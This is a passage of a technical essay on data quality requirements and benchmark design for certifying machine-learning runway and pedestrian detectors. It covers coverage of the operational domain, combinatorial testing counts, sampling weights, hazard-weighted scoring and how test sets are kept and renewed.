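A data quality requirement (DQR) is a condition derived from the ODD that a dataset can be checked against. Cappi and colleagues took four DQRs from the draft standard.

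| Requirement | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability: the images resemble what the real camera will record | They compared a few views by eye and left a full check for later | Not shown |
| Completeness: the data cover the ODD | Aircraft positions spanned the approach cone, and the airports were spread around the world | Partly shown, with no measure of combinations |
| Representativeness: each parameter has the specified range and distribution | Training and test images had similar distributions | Not shown for real landings |
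| Accuracy: the labels are correct and unambiguous | A program calculated the runway corners in synthetic images | Met, in their judgement |

The representativeness check is the weakest, because Cappi and colleagues compared the training set with a test set that they assumed faithfully represented the ODD. Both sets came mostly from the same generator, so they could match each other and still differ from real landings. Runways in the real images tended to be further towards the bottom right, probably because of the cameras' position in the cockpit.

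The comparison showed that the runway fills a large part of the view in few LARD images, so a detector might learn less about the last part of the approach. But without a stated minimum, nobody can say whether LARD has too few of these images.

The accuracy result also depends on knowing where each runway is. Bougacha and colleagues later found that different programs place the same runway in slightly different positions, so a correct calculation can still produce a wrong label.

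A dataset could fully meet the definition of representativeness and still have a serious gap, because the definition treats each parameter separately. Suppose half of all landings take place at night and a tenth in rain. A dataset with the same proportions would match on both parameters even if all its rain images were taken by day, and testing on it would not reveal that a detector fails in rain at night.

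### Counting the combinations

Checking combinations quickly becomes impractical. If engineers divide each of the six landing parameters into five ranges, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, or cells. Adding four types of weather and three levels of light raises the total to 187,500.

LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images. Even if each one were in a different cell, 77,500 cells, or 41%, would be empty. Its images can cover at most 15,625 cells, because they all show good weather in daylight. Many also show the same view, because Bougacha and colleagues rendered each camera position in five programs. They used 30 positions per runway, or roughly 29,400 in total. If these were distributed at random among the 15,625 cells, with each cell equally likely, about 15% of those cells would still be empty.

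One image per cell would also be too few to measure how often a detector fails there. Showing a failure rate below 1% in every cell would take about 300 independent images per cell by the zero-failure bound, or 56 million in total. The number of cells is also partly arbitrary. Using ten ranges for each landing parameter instead of five would give 12 million cells, without counting differences between airports or cameras. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues warn in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) that a valid test could need millions of samples in the worst case.

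The usual requirement is combinatorial coverage, which *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines as the share of valid combinations of t values that appear in a dataset. For full coverage at t = 2, testers need every pair of values, such as night with rain and rain with a steep approach, but not every combination of all eight factors. Each image covers many pairs. The table applies this measure to the six landing parameters, weather and light.

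| Values combined (t) | Combinations to cover | Covered by one image | Images needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 597 | 28 | 25 |
| 3 | 5,485 | 56 | 125 |
| 4 | 31,375 | 70 | 625 |
| All 8 | 187,500 | 1 | 187,500 |

The minimum in the last column is the number of possible combinations of values for the t factors that have the most values. For pairs (t = 2), the minimum is 25 images, because two landing parameters have five ranges each. A real set would need somewhat more, but still far fewer than it would take to cover every combination of all the factors.

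The case for testing combinations of only two to four factors comes from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which such tests could find more than 90% of software failures. It also acknowledges that some faults may appear only when more factors are combined. There is no strong reason to expect the same percentage for a neural network, which has no separate branch of code for rain or darkness. Much of the research on combinatorial coverage for deep learning has used MNIST, and *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised these applications.

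Testers also give up any estimate of the failure rate, because combinatorial coverage measures whether a combination is present, not how common it is in service. A complete set could consist mostly of situations that rarely arise. One success is also weak evidence of reliability. If a detector finds the runway in the only image of a combination, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for that combination is 95%.

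Images within a single range can still differ greatly. If distance is divided into five equal ranges, the nearest runs from 0.08 to 0.66 nautical miles, and the aiming point's markings appear about eight times larger at the near end than at the far end. An image from anywhere in that range would count as covering all of it. Engineers could reduce this problem by making the ranges narrower close to the runway.

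### Combinations that can't occur

Testers also have to know which combinations of parameter values are valid, so that they don't look for images of impossible conditions. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts can often give the range of each parameter but find it almost impossible to describe some of the links between parameters in advance, especially links that depend on the weather. For instance, an aircraft's landing speed varies with wind and visibility.

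They propose deriving the ODD from recorded operations. Each recorded condition xᵢ gets a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 further away. The scores combine into

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

and a new condition x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a set threshold. If two recordings give a condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and all others give 0, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the condition would be inside the ODD.

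This method can capture links that no expert thought to write down, but it makes the test of completeness circular. If nobody recorded a landing in snow, snow is outside the ODD, and the dataset looks complete without it. That is safe only if the system recognises snow and switches itself off. Christensen and colleagues also draw the boundary without considering how often a condition recurs, so engineers would still need separate data on frequencies. Recorded operations are therefore better suited to finding errors in an ODD written by experts than to replacing it.

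### A specification

No benchmark can fill every cell, so its makers have to decide which gaps matter and tell users about the rest. The specification below is for a runway or pedestrian detector. "Draft rule" refers to EASA's guidance and the unfinished ED-324.

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Stated function and ODD, with conditions recorded for every image | Draft rule |
| Known sampling weights | Draft rule for the distribution, inference for publishing the weights |
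| Separate results for edge cases | Draft rule for covering them, inference for reporting them separately |
| Real data to check synthetic data | Draft rule and studies |
| Sequences | Studies |
| Scores weighted by hazard | Inference |
| Audited labels | Draft rule for accuracy, studies for the audit |
| Hidden and renewed test set | Studies for hiding it, inference for renewing it |
| Independent keeper | Inference |

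The function and ODD must be defined first, because without them nobody can tell which images are missing. Each image also needs a record of its conditions. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a scoring method on a detector for surveillance aircraft and gave the detector's dataset a lower score because some records lacked the light or weather. Using a program to label the missing conditions afterwards would introduce errors.

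Sampling weights show how common each condition is in service compared with its share of the test set. Cappi and colleagues point out that the right weather distribution depends on the airport, with Toulouse and Montreal as examples. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of clear runways and 5% of snow-covered ones. If snow affects 0.1% of landings at one airport and 10% at another, the overall miss rates are 0.105% and 0.59%. A single published average would be wrong for at least one of the two airports. If the benchmark's makers publish the results for each condition, an applicant can weight them for its own routes. Engineers can estimate those weights from weather records and flight data, much as they build encounter models from radar records.

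Edge cases need separate results because a good average can hide poor performance on them. A benchmark might have ten groups, such as low sun, snow and night rain, with 300 independent approaches in each. If a detector had no failures in a group, that would support a claim that its failure rate there is below about 1%. At three minutes per approach, the 3,000 approaches would make 150 hours of video, less than the 164 hours in Amazon's dataset of other aircraft. Flying would be the expensive part, since the approaches would have to cover many airports and days, and crews would have to wait for the right weather. The benchmark would still be far too small to demonstrate a rate of one failure in ten million hours, but it would expose a detector that fails on one in twenty approaches in snow.

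Simulated images can fill more of the cells, provided someone checks them against real ones. One way to do this would be to record real approaches, render the same views in the simulator and run the detector on both. Suppose that in 400 pairs the detector fails only on the real image in 30 cases and only on the simulated one in 10. The simulated images then understate the detector's failure rate by five percentage points. Similar failure rates would not be enough to validate the simulator, because the detector might fail on different views in each set. The comparison also has to cover each condition separately, since a simulator may render clear days well and wet runways badly.

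Sequences matter because a tracker can bridge one missed frame but not a long run of them. They also show how conditions change during an approach. Cappi and colleagues want scenarios based on real traffic, including landings in a crosswind, when the aircraft flies with its nose turned into the wind and straightens up just before touchdown. Images from random camera positions can include each of those angles but not the movement between them. For a car, a sequence could show a pedestrian who disappears behind a van and reappears in front of it. Closed-loop tests also need a simulator, which the benchmark's makers should supply.

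Ordinary accuracy counts a missed runway and a false alarm as equal errors. A benchmark could instead weight errors using the severity scale that safety engineers already apply to failures. The FAA accepts a major failure about a hundred times as often as a hazardous one, so if a false alarm is major and a miss is hazardous, each miss should count as a hundred false alarms. A detector with 2 misses and 100 false alarms would score 300 penalty points, and one with 4 misses and 20 false alarms would score 420. The second detector is more dangerous, although it makes far fewer errors. The severity of each error depends on the rest of the system, so the benchmark should also report misses and false alarms separately so that applicants can apply their own weights.

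Labels must be more accurate than the detectors being tested. An auditor who checks 3,000 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes can claim an error rate below about 0.1%. The auditor also has to search for unlabelled objects, since a sample of existing labels would not include the pedestrians overlooked in KITTI. Galibert and colleagues warn that even experts label somewhat subjectively, so two people should label difficult images independently and a third should settle any disagreement.

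The test images should stay secret, because developers who see which images their detector fails on can fix it for those images alone. Testers should also replace the images regularly, because each score reveals a little about even a secret test, and because runways, cars and cameras change. Simulated images are easy to replace. Ducoffe and colleagues released LARD's image generator, so a tester could generate images from new positions for every round, although developers can train on images from the same generator. Real images take longer to replace, and the new set may be harder than the old one, as happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set. Testers could correct for that by running a few unchanged reference models on both sets. If every reference model scores three points lower on the new set, a new detector that scores three points lower there than its predecessor did on the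 old set is probably no worse.

A national testing laboratory could keep the images; a manufacturer that sells detectors would be a poor choice. LNE, the French metrology institute and one of MLEAP's three partners, has evaluated AI systems more than 950 times since 2008. The keeper would need a long-term budget so that investigators could repeat an old test after an accident. JARVIS (2026), a white paper from a research project on building datasets, treats long-term maintenance as part of a dataset's life cycle. The keeper would also need recordings from airlines and carmakers, which have so far had little reason to share them. Authorities could give them a reason by granting credit for results on the benchmark, but none of the draft rules described here is known to offer this.

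### One benchmark and many products

A detector could pass every part of such a benchmark and still be unsafe in a particular aircraft. An authority approves a specific combination of network, computer and camera. The aircraft's windscreen may bend the light, its camera may sit higher than those in the benchmark, and its computer may drop frames when it gets hot. Developers also have a reason to tune their detectors to a shared test, so after a few years a high score may mostly reflect how much tuning they have done.

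The objection about products is correct, and a better benchmark would not remove it, but the benchmark could still play a smaller role. A manufacturer could fly a sample of approaches with its own camera and compare its results with the benchmark's, condition by condition. If they agree, the manufacturer has some reason to rely on the benchmark for rare conditions that it could not film often enough. If its detector misses three times as many runways at night as the benchmark results had indicated, the shared results don't transfer. In both cases, the manufacturer needs its own recordings as well as the shared ones.

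Tuning a model to a benchmark does less harm when the benchmark resembles the conditions the model will face in service. A developer who improves a detector's score on snow-covered runways by collecting more pictures of snow has probably made the detector safer. The harm comes from changes that raise the score without improving performance in service. New test images can expose many of these changes, because the score of a detector tuned to the old images should fall more on the new ones than the reference models' scores do.

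Secrecy and renewal can't help with conditions that the benchmark leaves out. Developers would have less reason to work on those conditions, and their products could share the same weakness, which would make a second supplier's detector a poor backup. The keeper could reduce this risk by adding conditions from accident reports and failures in service, but manufacturers would still have to look for hazards that the benchmark doesn't include.
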